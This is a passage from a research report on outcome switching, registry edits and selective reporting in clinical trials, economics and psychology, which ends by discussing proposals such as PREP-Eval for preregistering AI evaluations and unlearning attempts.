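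The effect of the remaining gap depends on which trials are missing, and neither DeVito's team nor the FDA has reported whether they were mostly failures. If sponsors are equally likely to leave out successes and failures, the reported results are a smaller but fair sample. The effect can be large if sponsors hold back the failures, as it was for the older antidepressants in Turner and colleagues' study, where about the same share of trials was missing from the journals. Each overdue trial at least has an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, with a sponsor's name and a date.

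## Outcome switching in registered trials

A researcher can register a trial on time, publish its results and still report a different outcome from the one registered. Turner and colleagues found 11 antidepressant trials whose published articles replaced the result for the planned outcome with a more favourable one, but few readers at the time could look up the plan. Anyone can now check it in a register, yet about a third of published trials still depart from the registered primary outcome, usually with no mention of the change.

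### How to find a switch

To find a switch, a checker needs the register entry as it stood when the trial began, the later edits to that entry, and the published paper. Researchers can update an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov at any time, but the register keeps the earlier versions. The checker lists the outcomes in the last version dated before the trial started and looks for each one in the paper. An outcome may be missing, or measured at a different time from the one registered. A primary outcome may have become a secondary (less important) one, or the reverse. The paper may also report outcomes that were not in the entry.

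The checker then looks for an explanation. CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that 585 journals endorse, allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial has begun, as long as they declare and explain the changes in the paper.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reproduces two examples from work by Calméjane and colleagues. In one trial, the registered primary outcome was sharpness of vision at six months, but the paper reported how many people became short-sighted over three years. In the other, a trial of an ultrasound treatment for tremor, the registered primary outcome was the severity of complications. The paper's primary outcome was improvement in hand tremor after three months, which the researchers had registered in a broader form as a secondary outcome. Someone who read only the paper would think the trial was designed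 mainly to show that the treatment worked, when its registered purpose was mainly to check its safety.

### How often outcomes change

Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, tested how well the journal editors' 2005 rule was working. They collected 323 cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials from leading journals, all indexed in 2008. Only 147 (45.5 per cent) had been adequately registered, meaning before the trial ended and with a clearly stated primary outcome. In 46 of those (31 per cent), the published outcomes differed from the registered ones.

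Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect of the change in only 23 of the 46 trials. The change favoured a statistically significant result in 19 of those 23 (83 per cent). If changes were equally likely to favour or disfavour a significant result, 19 or more of 23 would favour one by chance less than once in 700 tries.

Later evidence suggests a weaker bias. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* pooled 24 articles on this question and estimated that between 49 and 66 per cent of changes favoured significant results, a range that just includes an even split. These figures may be too low because checkers often can't see the results for outcomes that researchers dropped.

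*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) made a similar count from a random selection of medical articles, ten years after Mathieu and colleagues.

| | Mathieu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials checked | 323 | 559 |
| Not registered | 27.6% | 0.7% |
| Registered only after the trial ended | 14.9% | 16.5% |
| Primary outcome missing or unclear in the entry | 12.1% | 13.2% |
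| Registered in time with a clear primary outcome | 45.5% | 69.6% |
| Of these, primary outcome changed | 31% | 33% |

The samples differ, so small gaps between their results mean little. But unregistered trials had almost disappeared, while the share of trials with a changed outcome was about the same.

The pooled evidence is similar. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* combined 70 articles that had checked the primary outcomes of 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that 29 to 37 per cent of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50 to 75 per cent had at least one in a secondary outcome. An earlier review, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015), found a median of 31 per cent for primary outcomes. Later articles did not find detectably lower rates than earlier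 ones.

The results behind these averages vary widely, and by the same estimate a new article of this kind could find anything from 10 to 68 per cent. Many of the pooled articles did not report which version of the entry they had used, or whether the papers disclosed the changes. In the articles that did report disclosure, only about 4 to 19 per cent of studies with a discrepancy disclosed it.

### Sixty-seven trials in five leading journals

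Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, went further and tried to correct the papers. They checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers. The team compared each paper with the trial's protocol if they could find one written before the trial began, and otherwise with its register entry. One researcher examined each trial, another verified the work, and a senior colleague then repeated it.

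The researchers running these trials had named 97 primary and 818 secondary outcomes in advance. They left 19 of the primary and 367 of the secondary outcomes out of their papers, almost six per trial. They also added 365 outcomes, or 5.4 per trial, without saying that these were new, and moved another five between primary and secondary.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
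|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |

The *BMJ*'s 25 per cent is based on only four primary outcomes, so it says almost nothing about that journal.

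By CONSORT's standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87 per cent) needed a correction, though adding a single secondary outcome without declaring it was enough to count. Thirteen trials (19 per cent) had the more serious fault of leaving out a primary outcome altogether.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish the letters it accepted, although it gives readers only two weeks to submit a letter about a paper. Only the *BMJ* formally corrected any outcome reporting, and it did so for one trial.

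### What editors and authors replied

COMPare's own members documented these exchanges, chose the quotations, and judged nearly all the criticism of their work to be wrong. But they also published their data sheets for every trial and acknowledged two errors among the 756 discrepancies they reported.

Editors at *Annals* rightly argued that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (2026) found that 90 of 100 publicly funded British trials reported changes to their methods, with an average of more than eight changes across all 100. Some changes clarified an outcome, while others added one, such as tests for food allergy. But COMPare had counted any change declared in a trial's paper as correct reporting. Goldacre and colleagues also added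 two outcomes to their own study after it began, and declared this in their paper.

The *Annals* editors also said that they relied mainly on protocols because register entries are often vague or out of date. Protocols are usually more detailed, and accusing researchers of switching outcomes would be unfair if they had followed a protocol written before the trial. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a pre-trial protocol that outsiders could read. One paper said its protocol was available on request, but when COMPare asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected the paper's data sharing statement. In April 2016, the journal began requiring protocols for publication alongside all future trials, a change it said it had already planned.

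The *New England Journal of Medicine* said that it had never required authors to follow CONSORT and did not have space for every secondary outcome. The papers it published nevertheless included 63 new outcomes that were not declared as new. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries.

Trial authors answered 20 of the 23 published letters, and a companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), analysed their answers. One of the better arguments concerned PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for high blood pressure. Its researchers had published their analysis plan and listed all the reported outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. Until then, they could not have known which outcome would make a drug look good, which greatly reduces the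 risk that results drove the choice. (Larch's engineers would have no such protection, since they see each score as soon as a test ends.) Still, the trial's documents from around the same time listed conflicting sets of outcomes, and readers could not know about the changes unless the paper declared them.

In another trial, the authors had split length of hospital stay into separate figures for patients who survived and patients who died. Otherwise, a treatment that killed patients early could have seemed to shorten their stay. That is a good reason for the change, and the authors could have explained it in the paper in one sentence.

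A team that published a trial in the *BMJ* objected that COMPare counted the same measurement at several times as several outcomes. The team had measured depression and anxiety at six follow-up points, which gives 12 results and, as with Larch's twenty attempts, more chances of a lucky one. Goldacre and colleagues are therefore right that researchers should name the time point in advance. But the team is also right that the count exaggerated the harm in this case, because its paper reported the results for every time point, including the less favourable ones.

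### Edits to the entry

Researchers can also make a switch harder to see by changing the register entry to match the paper. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, downloaded every version of the entries for 1,746 trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017. In 393 trials (23 per cent), someone had edited the primary outcome after the trial began. Most edits were minor, such as a change in timing or an added detail. In 142 trials (8 per cent), someone had added a primary outcome, removed one or swapped one with a secondary outcome.

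Holst and colleagues then compared the entries with the papers for a random sample of 292 trials:

- In 120 trials (41 per cent), the paper differed from the latest version of the entry.
- In another 41 (14 per cent), the paper matched the latest version, but the primary outcome had changed at some point since the trial began.

A checker who looked only at the latest version would therefore miss 41 of the 161 trials with changes. Thirteen of those 41 involved a major change. Only two of the 161 papers mentioned that the outcome had changed.

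The timing of an edit affects how suspicious it is. Across the full set of trials, 9 per cent had their primary outcome edited between completion and publication, when researchers may already have seen the results. Another 8 per cent had it edited after publication, which is too late to influence the paper but can make the paper appear to have followed the plan.

*Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) shows that the amount of switching found can depend heavily on which version of the registry entry is compared with the paper. Across 122 trials, there were 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last versions of the entry, but only nine between the last version and the paper. (These figures seem to count changes rather than trials, since the same table gives 153 for secondary outcomes.) Some edits were probably sensible,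 because doctors were still learning about the disease. But checking papers against the last version alone would have made switching look rare. The same caution applies to *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026), which found that the paper and the final entry disagreed on the primary outcome in only eight of 45 trials.

Frequent edits don't necessarily mean misconduct. In the German data, 47 per cent of company-sponsored trials had edited primary outcomes, compared with 14 per cent of other trials. Holst and colleagues suggest that companies may be better at keeping their entries current. This fits the pooled evidence, in which industry-funded studies were somewhat less likely than others to have an outcome discrepancy.

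Disclosure also varies by field. *Incidence of Primary End Point Changes* (2023) found that 19 per cent of 755 late-stage cancer trials had changed the primary outcome after they began, and that 70 per cent of those trials did not report the change in a published article. This disclosure rate is poor, but much higher than two papers in 161.

### Entries too vague to check

All these counts depend on the registry entries being specific. Holst and colleagues give a change from "seizure rate" to "seizure rate as recorded by family members" as an example of a minor edit. Researchers who register only "seizure rate" can later choose who counts the seizures and over what period. Any choice will match the entry, so they never need to switch outcomes. Larch would have the same freedom if it registered only that it would test the model's knowledge of pathogens.

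Register entries often define the primary outcome incompletely. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* (2023) counted a primary outcome as completely defined if the text gave both the method and the time of measurement. By this standard, 84 per cent of the outcomes in journal articles were completely defined, but only 44 per cent of those in register entries were.

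Vague entries also distort the statistics on switching. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* (2018), 26 per cent of 413 trials published a primary outcome that clearly differed from the first registered one, and another 13 per cent had entries too vague to compare. Mathieu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues excluded such trials when calculating their rates of about a third. Nobody knows in how many of the excluded trials the researchers chose the outcome after seeing the data. Penalising switching without requiring precise entries gives researchers a reason to be vague, because a vague entry protects them from being caught in a switch.

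### Who makes the comparison

A precise registry entry reveals outcome switching only if someone compares it with the published paper. The COMPare team took one to seven hours per trial to do this, so the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s suggestion that interested readers could check for themselves is unrealistic.

Peer reviewers are well placed to catch outcome switching before a paper is published. In a survey by Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, only a third of 676 reviewers had looked at the register entry for the trial they assessed. Of those who found discrepancies, 89 per cent said they had mentioned them in their comments, and 20 per cent had advised the editor against accepting the paper. Some reviewers may wrongly remember having checked the register, so the true share could be lower.

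This suggests that journals should show reviewers the entry, but *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* mentions a trial that tested this and found no effect. The reviewers still had to compare the entry with the manuscript on top of their usual work. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes an alternative, in which a journal assigns one reviewer solely to make this comparison. In a pilot with 21 manuscripts, authors addressed most of these reviewers' comments. The pilot shows that the approach is workable, but it can't show how many switches the approach prevents because it had no comparison group.

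Journals could also shift some of the work to authors. Goldacre and colleagues point out that an editor who suspects a discrepancy can ask the authors about it, whereas outsiders must be almost certain before they complain.

Software might further reduce the time needed for these checks. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether language models can judge if two descriptions of an outcome match, without task-specific training. People find this hard too. Holst and colleagues measured agreement between their own reviewers on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Agreement was 0.81 when the reviewers compared two versions of a registry entry but only 0.46 when they compared an entry with a paper, partly because some papers never clearly named a primary outcome. Software could shorten the search, but it could not recover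 a time of measurement that the researchers never wrote down.

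## Whether registration changed reported results in medicine, economics and psychology

About a third of published trials depart from their registered primary outcome, so registration doesn't force researchers to keep to their plans. It may still have reduced selective reporting. If it has, claims of success should have become rarer, journals should have published more failures, and fewer results should barely reach statistical significance. Researchers have looked for all three changes and found some of them.

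It is much harder to show that registration was the cause. The cleanest test would be to require a random group of researchers to register and compare their publications with everyone else's, but none of the studies below did this. Some compare results from before and after a new rule, so anything else that changed in the same years could explain the difference. Others compare registered with unregistered studies from the same period, but researchers who choose to register may be more careful to begin with and would have reported honestly anyway. Self-selection can also work the other way, if researchers with something to hide file a minimal entry to look respectable.

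### What researchers commit to

The word "preregistration" covers commitments of very different strength, and this accounts for some of the disagreement between studies.

| | What researchers fix in advance | Who reviews the plan beforehand | When a journal decides whether to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare registration | A short entry with the design, dates and main outcomes | Usually nobody | After the results |
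| Registration with an analysis plan | Also the exact measurements, data cleaning and statistical tests | Usually nobody | After the results |
| Registered Report | The full study protocol | The journal's peer reviewers | Before the study begins |

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, explain that economists and psychologists use the word "preregistration" differently. In psychology it normally implies an analysis plan. The American Economic Association (AEA), which runs the main register for economics experiments, makes the plan optional. About half of researchers include one, and nobody vets it. Economists can therefore truthfully describe a trial as registered even when its entry commits them to very little.

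Decker and Ottaviani (2023) note in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* that ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't require a complete analysis plan at registration and that such plans are uncommon there. Most of the medical evidence is therefore about registration without a complete plan, which makes it closer to the evidence from economics than to that from psychology.

### Large heart-disease trials

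*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports the largest change. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), each costing more than 500,000 dollars a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 per cent) published in 2000 or later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

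Unpublished failures are unlikely to explain the drop in reported successes. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because nearly all of them are published, and hiding failures in the later period would have raised the share of successes.

Their best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant favourable result on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose an outcome after seeing the data, they could have claimed success in about half of these trials, which is close to the rate among the earlier trials. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't name a primary outcome.

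This shows that the later researchers had the opportunity to switch, but establishing whether the earlier ones switched would require comparing the old papers with the original protocols.

The dates also don't fit the theory well. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had started before then, including two in 1991. Their researchers must have registered them partway through or near the end. Late registration can still prevent switching if nobody has seen the results, but the register can't have influenced these trials' design.

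Kaplan and Irvin considered several other causes. Tougher comparisons don't explain the change, since about 60 per cent of trials in both periods used a placebo. Better ordinary care might, because patients who already receive good treatment have less to gain from a new one. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

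Success was also harder to achieve in the later trials. On a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list, about half of the earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. But this can't account for the whole drop, because successes also fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that counted illnesses or deaths.

*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 very large trials (28 per cent) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Compared with that figure, the old rate of 57 per cent looks high and the new rate of 8 per cent looks low, so chance may have raised the first and lowered the second, exaggerating the contrast. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't claim that registration caused the change.

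### Approved drugs before and after the 2007 Act

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined the trials behind 37 neurological and psychiatric drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. It compared trials that were subject to the FDA Amendments Act with trials that were not and, like Turner and colleagues, used the FDA's verdict on each trial as the standard. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* describes the same comparison for heart and diabetes drugs.

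| | Neurological and psychiatric drugs, before the Act | After | Heart and diabetes drugs, before the Act | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 101 | 41 | 105 | 78 |
| Registered | 64% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Published | 90% | 100% | 89% | 97% |
| Published articles that agreed with the FDA | 84 of 91 | 40 of 41 | 78 of 93 | 74 of 76 |
| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | 29 | 6 | 25 | 7 |

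Reporting improved on every measure, but the last row limits what anyone can conclude, because selective reporting mainly affects failures and the later groups contain very few. In Zou and colleagues' earlier group, companies left 10 of the 29 unsuccessful trials unpublished and presented another seven misleadingly. In the later group, they published all six unsuccessful trials and presented one misleadingly. Even at the earlier publication rate of 19 in 29, there would have been about an 8 per cent chance of all six being published.

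The later groups probably have few failures because of how drugs entered the sample. A trial counted as "after" only if it was still running in late 2007 or began later, and the drug had to win approval by the end of 2014. These criteria favour drugs that succeeded quickly. Abandoned drugs, whose makers have the least reason to publish, are missing from the sample.

All 41 later trials in Zou and colleagues' study had results on ClinicalTrials.gov. That is a far higher rate than for covered trials in general, probably because companies seeking approval must certify that they have complied. The study is therefore good evidence that companies report results when a regulator whose approval they need is checking, but weaker evidence about what registration does elsewhere.

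Zou and colleagues also can't separate the Act's effect from that of the journal editors' 2005 rule or the campaigns for openness in the same years. They suggest that the editors' rule may not have affected publication, since it required researchers to register trials but not to report the results.

### The manufacturer's advantage

Different organisations often test the same two drugs against each other. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, used such trials to examine whether a drug does better when its own maker pays. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It came out ahead in only one of three trials with other funding.

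In trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same alternative without its manufacturer. This advantage was about half the average difference between a drug and its comparison, which was 0.35. Trial length, dose and patients' age or severity of illness didn't explain the advantage. Manufacturers were more likely to publish a trial when their own drug did well, but this pattern was weak for drugs without a sponsor. Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials could account for between half and 90 per cent of the advantage, though this depends on guesses about those trials.

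If hidden failures create the advantage, registration should shrink it. Oostrom tested this by comparing trials published up to 2005 with later ones, and preregistered trials with the rest:

| Trials | Manufacturer's advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.17 |
| Published up to 2005 | 0.22 |
| Published after 2005 | 0.07 |
| Not preregistered | 0.19 |
| Preregistered | 0.00 |

The advantage seems to disappear among preregistered trials, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about zero to twice the figure in the table. The fall after 2005 is statistically more certain but harder to attribute to registration, because the reporting law and the new norms of openness came in the same years. Preregistered trials also took place, on average, about ten years later than other trials of the same drugs.

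The drugs tested also changed over time. Oostrom found that the manufacturer's advantage was larger for drugs that were among the first of their class. Later trials may include more drugs that entered their class late, whose makers had less to gain from an impressive result. The comparison measures the advantage within the same pair of drugs, but the pairs in the later trials may not be the same as those in the earlier ones.

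Oostrom's data included results for only 23 per cent of the 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that registration solved the problem. If most registered trials still had no visible results, it is surprising that the advantage of sponsored drugs disappeared. Companies may have stopped choosing which trials to publish based on their results, or the data may include too few preregistered trials to show an advantage that persists.

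### Results just past the threshold

Researchers can also look for selective reporting in the pattern of many results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment made no difference. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant. P-hacking means trying different analyses and reporting the ones that reach this threshold.

Decker and Ottaviani converted each p-value into a z-score:

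$$z = -\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A p-value of 0.06 becomes a $z$ of 1.88, 0.05 becomes 1.96 and 0.04 becomes 2.05. There is no medical reason for results just above 1.96 to be much more common than results just below it. If the number of results jumps at 1.96, researchers have probably adjusted some analyses to reach that threshold or left out some results that fell short.

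This test has an advantage over counting successes. A company usually takes a drug into large trials only after promising small ones, so the large trials should succeed more often even if everyone is honest. This raises the share of significant results but doesn't create a jump exactly at 1.96.

Decker and Ottaviani collected 10,120 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,810 drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The number of results jumped at the threshold for statistical significance among trials registered after their start date, but not among those registered on or before it. For secondary outcomes, on which much less depends, the distribution was smooth in both groups, as one would expect if sponsors manipulate only the results that matter to them.

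Decker and Ottaviani also considered self-selection. They controlled for other signs of careful work, such as blinding and an independent data monitoring committee, and compared trials run by the same sponsor. The difference remained, so it can't come only from honest companies registering on time and dishonest ones registering late. Self-selection could still contribute, because careful and careless teams can work for the same company.

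The late group also includes trials registered only a few days after they began, which US law allows, and nobody could have seen the results by then. Either the jump comes from trials registered much later, or late registration reflects general carelessness and didn't itself make the manipulation possible. The sample leaves out every trial whose sponsor never reported results, so it can't show whether registration exposes unreported trials.

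Decker and Ottaviani, as well as Brodeur and colleagues, mention an unpublished study with a contrary result. Fang, Gordon and Humphreys compared medical articles from before and after journals began to require registration and found no change in the pattern of p-values near the significance threshold. Journals enforced the requirement loosely, so the study may show only that a weakly enforced rule has little effect.

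### Economics experiments

Brodeur and colleagues applied similar methods to 15,992 test results from 314 articles reporting randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had an analysis plan.

Among results with a z-score between 1.46 and 2.46, the share that was statistically significant (above 1.96) was only 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a statistical model of publication, significant results were an estimated 1.67 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones in trials that weren't preregistered, and 1.65 times as likely in those that were. Registration alone seems to have made no difference.

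Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if researchers registered it at any time before it ended. When they required registration before the trial started, only 29 articles qualified, and results still bunched near the significance threshold.

An analysis plan did seem to matter. Among preregistered trials, those with a plan had a share of results just past the threshold that was about 10 percentage points lower, and an estimated publication ratio of 1.38 rather than 2.09.

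Trials with a plan did not have significantly fewer results just past the threshold than unregistered trials, which weakens the case for plans. Much of the contrast between trials registered with and without a plan arises because those without one had unusually many such results. A plan may restrain researchers, but researchers who expect to need some freedom may also choose to register without one. Brodeur and colleagues mention selection and unmeasured differences as possible explanations.

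They found no difference between trials with and without a plan at the looser 10 per cent threshold, though one might expect a difference there too if plans really restrained p-hacking. They had not preregistered the comparison of trials with and without plans, and they call it exploratory. Part of their own study did have a plan, but they say they can't prove that they posted it before running any analysis. A dated register entry is of limited use when nobody can tell when the researchers first looked at the data.

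Brodeur and colleagues also read the registry entries and found that about a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the entry didn't mention. In eight articles, none of the main results matched the entry. Some entries were vague, promising only to measure "health outcomes" or "female empowerment". Results matched vague entries more often (74 per cent) than specific ones (68 per cent), because almost anything fits a vague description. Articles with specific entries didn't clearly show less p-hacking, although the number of articles was small.

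Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in the AEA's register. By January 2020, it held more than 2,165 trials, but researchers had registered only 1,153 of them in advance, according to figures that Brodeur and colleagues take from Banerjee and colleagues. Abrams, Libgober and List found that about 90 per cent of the economics trials in their sample weren't registered. They also audited the entries and concluded that most lacked enough detail to help a reader judge the results. According to Decker and Ottaviani, Abrams and colleagues also found no sign that registration reduced p-hacking in a random sample of economics trials. This finding is useful because Brodeur and colleagues looked only at leading journals.

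The AEA's journals have required registration for field experiments since January 2018, yet only 35 per cent of the test results in those journals came from trials that met Brodeur and colleagues' definition of preregistered. A trial registered after it ended can have the same kind of reference number in the published paper as a preregistered one.

Registration also had less misconduct to prevent here than in some other research. About half of the results in the sample were not significant, and economists who run randomised trials show fewer signs of p-hacking than those who use other methods. A small effect of registration would be hard to detect in such data. The sample also includes only published articles, so trials that nobody wrote up could not affect the result.

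### Registered Reports in psychology

Psychologists have experimented with a stronger commitment, the Registered Report, in which authors send a journal their protocol before they run the study. Reviewers can object to the planned outcome measure or analysis while authors can still change it. The journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the result, so authors whose protocols are accepted lose little by reporting a failure.

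Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared Registered Reports with the standard psychology literature. According to Brodeur and colleagues' summary of the study, the format increased the reporting of negative results (those that didn't support the hypothesis). One would expect this if ordinary journals and authors filter out failures.

Self-selection is a serious concern in this comparison. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for a risky idea or to repeat someone else's doubtful experiment, because they expect a failure and want to be sure of publishing it. Registered Reports would then contain more failures even if the format changed nobody's behaviour. Self-selection seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the promise of publication removes an author's main reason to hide a failure. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the format and how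 much from the kinds of study people submit to it.

A record of what researchers planned to measure does much less by itself to prevent selective reporting. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2016) compared questionnaires held by Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, an outside programme that runs experiments for researchers, with the resulting articles. About 40 per cent of the studies failed to report all the experimental conditions, and about 70 per cent left out some of the outcomes. Some omissions may be harmless, as questionnaires often contain background questions.

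For 15 findings in psychology, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, with a large preregistered replication by several laboratories. The meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect in 12 cases, and its estimates were about three times as large on average. Besides being preregistered, the replications differed from the earlier studies in other ways, such as the number of participants and the coordination between laboratories. But teams that set out together to repeat a known experiment can't easily drop a disappointing result unnoticed.

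### Which part of registration matters

The evidence conflicts on whether a bare registry entry changes reported results. Drug trials registered before they start show a smoother pattern of results, while registration seems to make no difference in economics. One likely reason is that a short entry constrains a drug trial more than an economics study. Decker and Ottaviani's trials had about two primary p-values each, so naming the primary outcome largely determines which result will decide the trial's success. The economics articles averaged 51 test results each, and an entry that names a broad topic leaves most of the choices open. Oostrom also notes that medical researchers have firmer conventions about which outcomes to use.

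Unlearning attempts look more like the economics trials in this respect, because developers can choose from many tests and there is no agreed standard for which one determines success. Registering an attempt without an analysis plan would probably do little to prevent selective reporting.

The evidence for detailed plans comes mainly from Brodeur and colleagues' exploratory comparison of 44 articles with 39. A plan should help only if it is detailed enough. Ofosu and Posner (2021) read 195 plans that social scientists had registered between 2011 and 2016 and judged them not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose. The drug-trial results suggest that a full plan isn't always necessary if the registry entry names a clear primary outcome.

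Nobody has isolated the effect of outside review. Registered Reports combine it with a detailed plan and a promise of publication, and the promise alone might account for much of the increase in negative results. A journal could separate the effects of the review and the promise by reviewing some authors' plans without promising to publish, and promising other authors publication without a review.

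The duty to report has the most consistent support, although no study isolates its effect either. More unsuccessful drug trials were published after the 2007 Act, and Oostrom attributes most of the manufacturer's advantage to unpublished trials. This evidence is limited because it comes from companies seeking approval during a period of many reforms, and because the two before-and-after studies together include only 13 unsuccessful trials from after the Act.

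Making any of these commitments compulsory would also change who makes them. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between plans and credible results might not survive a requirement to file a plan. Most researchers who now attach a plan do so by choice. Under a mandate, researchers who now file sparse registry entries could file sparse plans.

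## Preregistration of AI evaluations so far

Preregistering evaluations of AI systems is voluntary and still rare. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that AI conferences and journals don't require it, and that workshops on it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, drew few submissions in 2020 and 2021. The existing work is mostly advice on how to preregister, plus a few studies that were themselves preregistered. Since every unlearning attempt ends with an evaluation, this work already covers part of what a register of attempts would need.

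Cheap computing makes selective reporting easier in AI than in most fields. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) points out that one more run often takes seconds and costs pennies, and that researchers can change the model, prompt wording, settings and scoring. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, under 2,430 combinations of reasonable choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none at all, or the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models that agreed and present their results as confirming one another.

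### PREP-Eval, step by step

The most detailed proposal comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning, registering and reporting an evaluation of any AI system. They wrote it mainly for small and medium-sized teams that have no established procedure of their own. It has six phases:

| Phase | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the system under test and what would count as success |
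| 2. Evaluation design | Choose and justify the tests, and decide how to analyse the results |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan, collect comments and deposit a dated copy (step 3.2) |
| 4. Data collection | Run pilots, then the full test |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions and file a final report that explains any deviations from the plan (step 6.4) |

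The deposited plan can be public or private. Evaluators who keep it private can still show it to a review board or another trusted party.

The protocol allows evaluators to return to an earlier phase at any time, and in step 5.1 they are supposed to look for unexpected patterns in the data and adjust the analysis plan. A disappointing score might influence them at that point. The safeguard is the dated original, which readers can compare with the final report only if they can see both.

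Evaluators could also cheat by running the whole study first and then registering a plan that fits the results. Carro and colleagues argue that feedback on public plans makes this harder, because others can ask for changes, and even a small compulsory change causes trouble for someone who has already finished. This safeguard works best when a study is hard to repeat. A psychologist who has tested 300 students can't easily call them back to answer a reworded question, but an AI evaluator can often rerun a test the same afternoon, already knowing roughly how it will turn out. If the plan is private and nobody reviews it, there is no such safeguard.

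PREP-Eval is a protocol for registering evaluations, not attempts to change a model. Larch could register its tests for the finished model, run them on the twentieth version and file an honest final report. The protocol would not require it to mention the nineteen versions it had rejected after informal checks. Carro and colleagues come closest to this problem when they discuss repeated evaluation during development. They suggest that developers specify in advance which tests will track progress and which they will hold out for the final model.

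Nobody yet knows whether the protocol changes what evaluators report. Carro and colleagues illustrate it only with five existing studies and one hypothetical case. They leave open who would maintain a repository of the plans. They mention that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in 2024 that it used preregistration to speed up its evaluations without lowering their quality.

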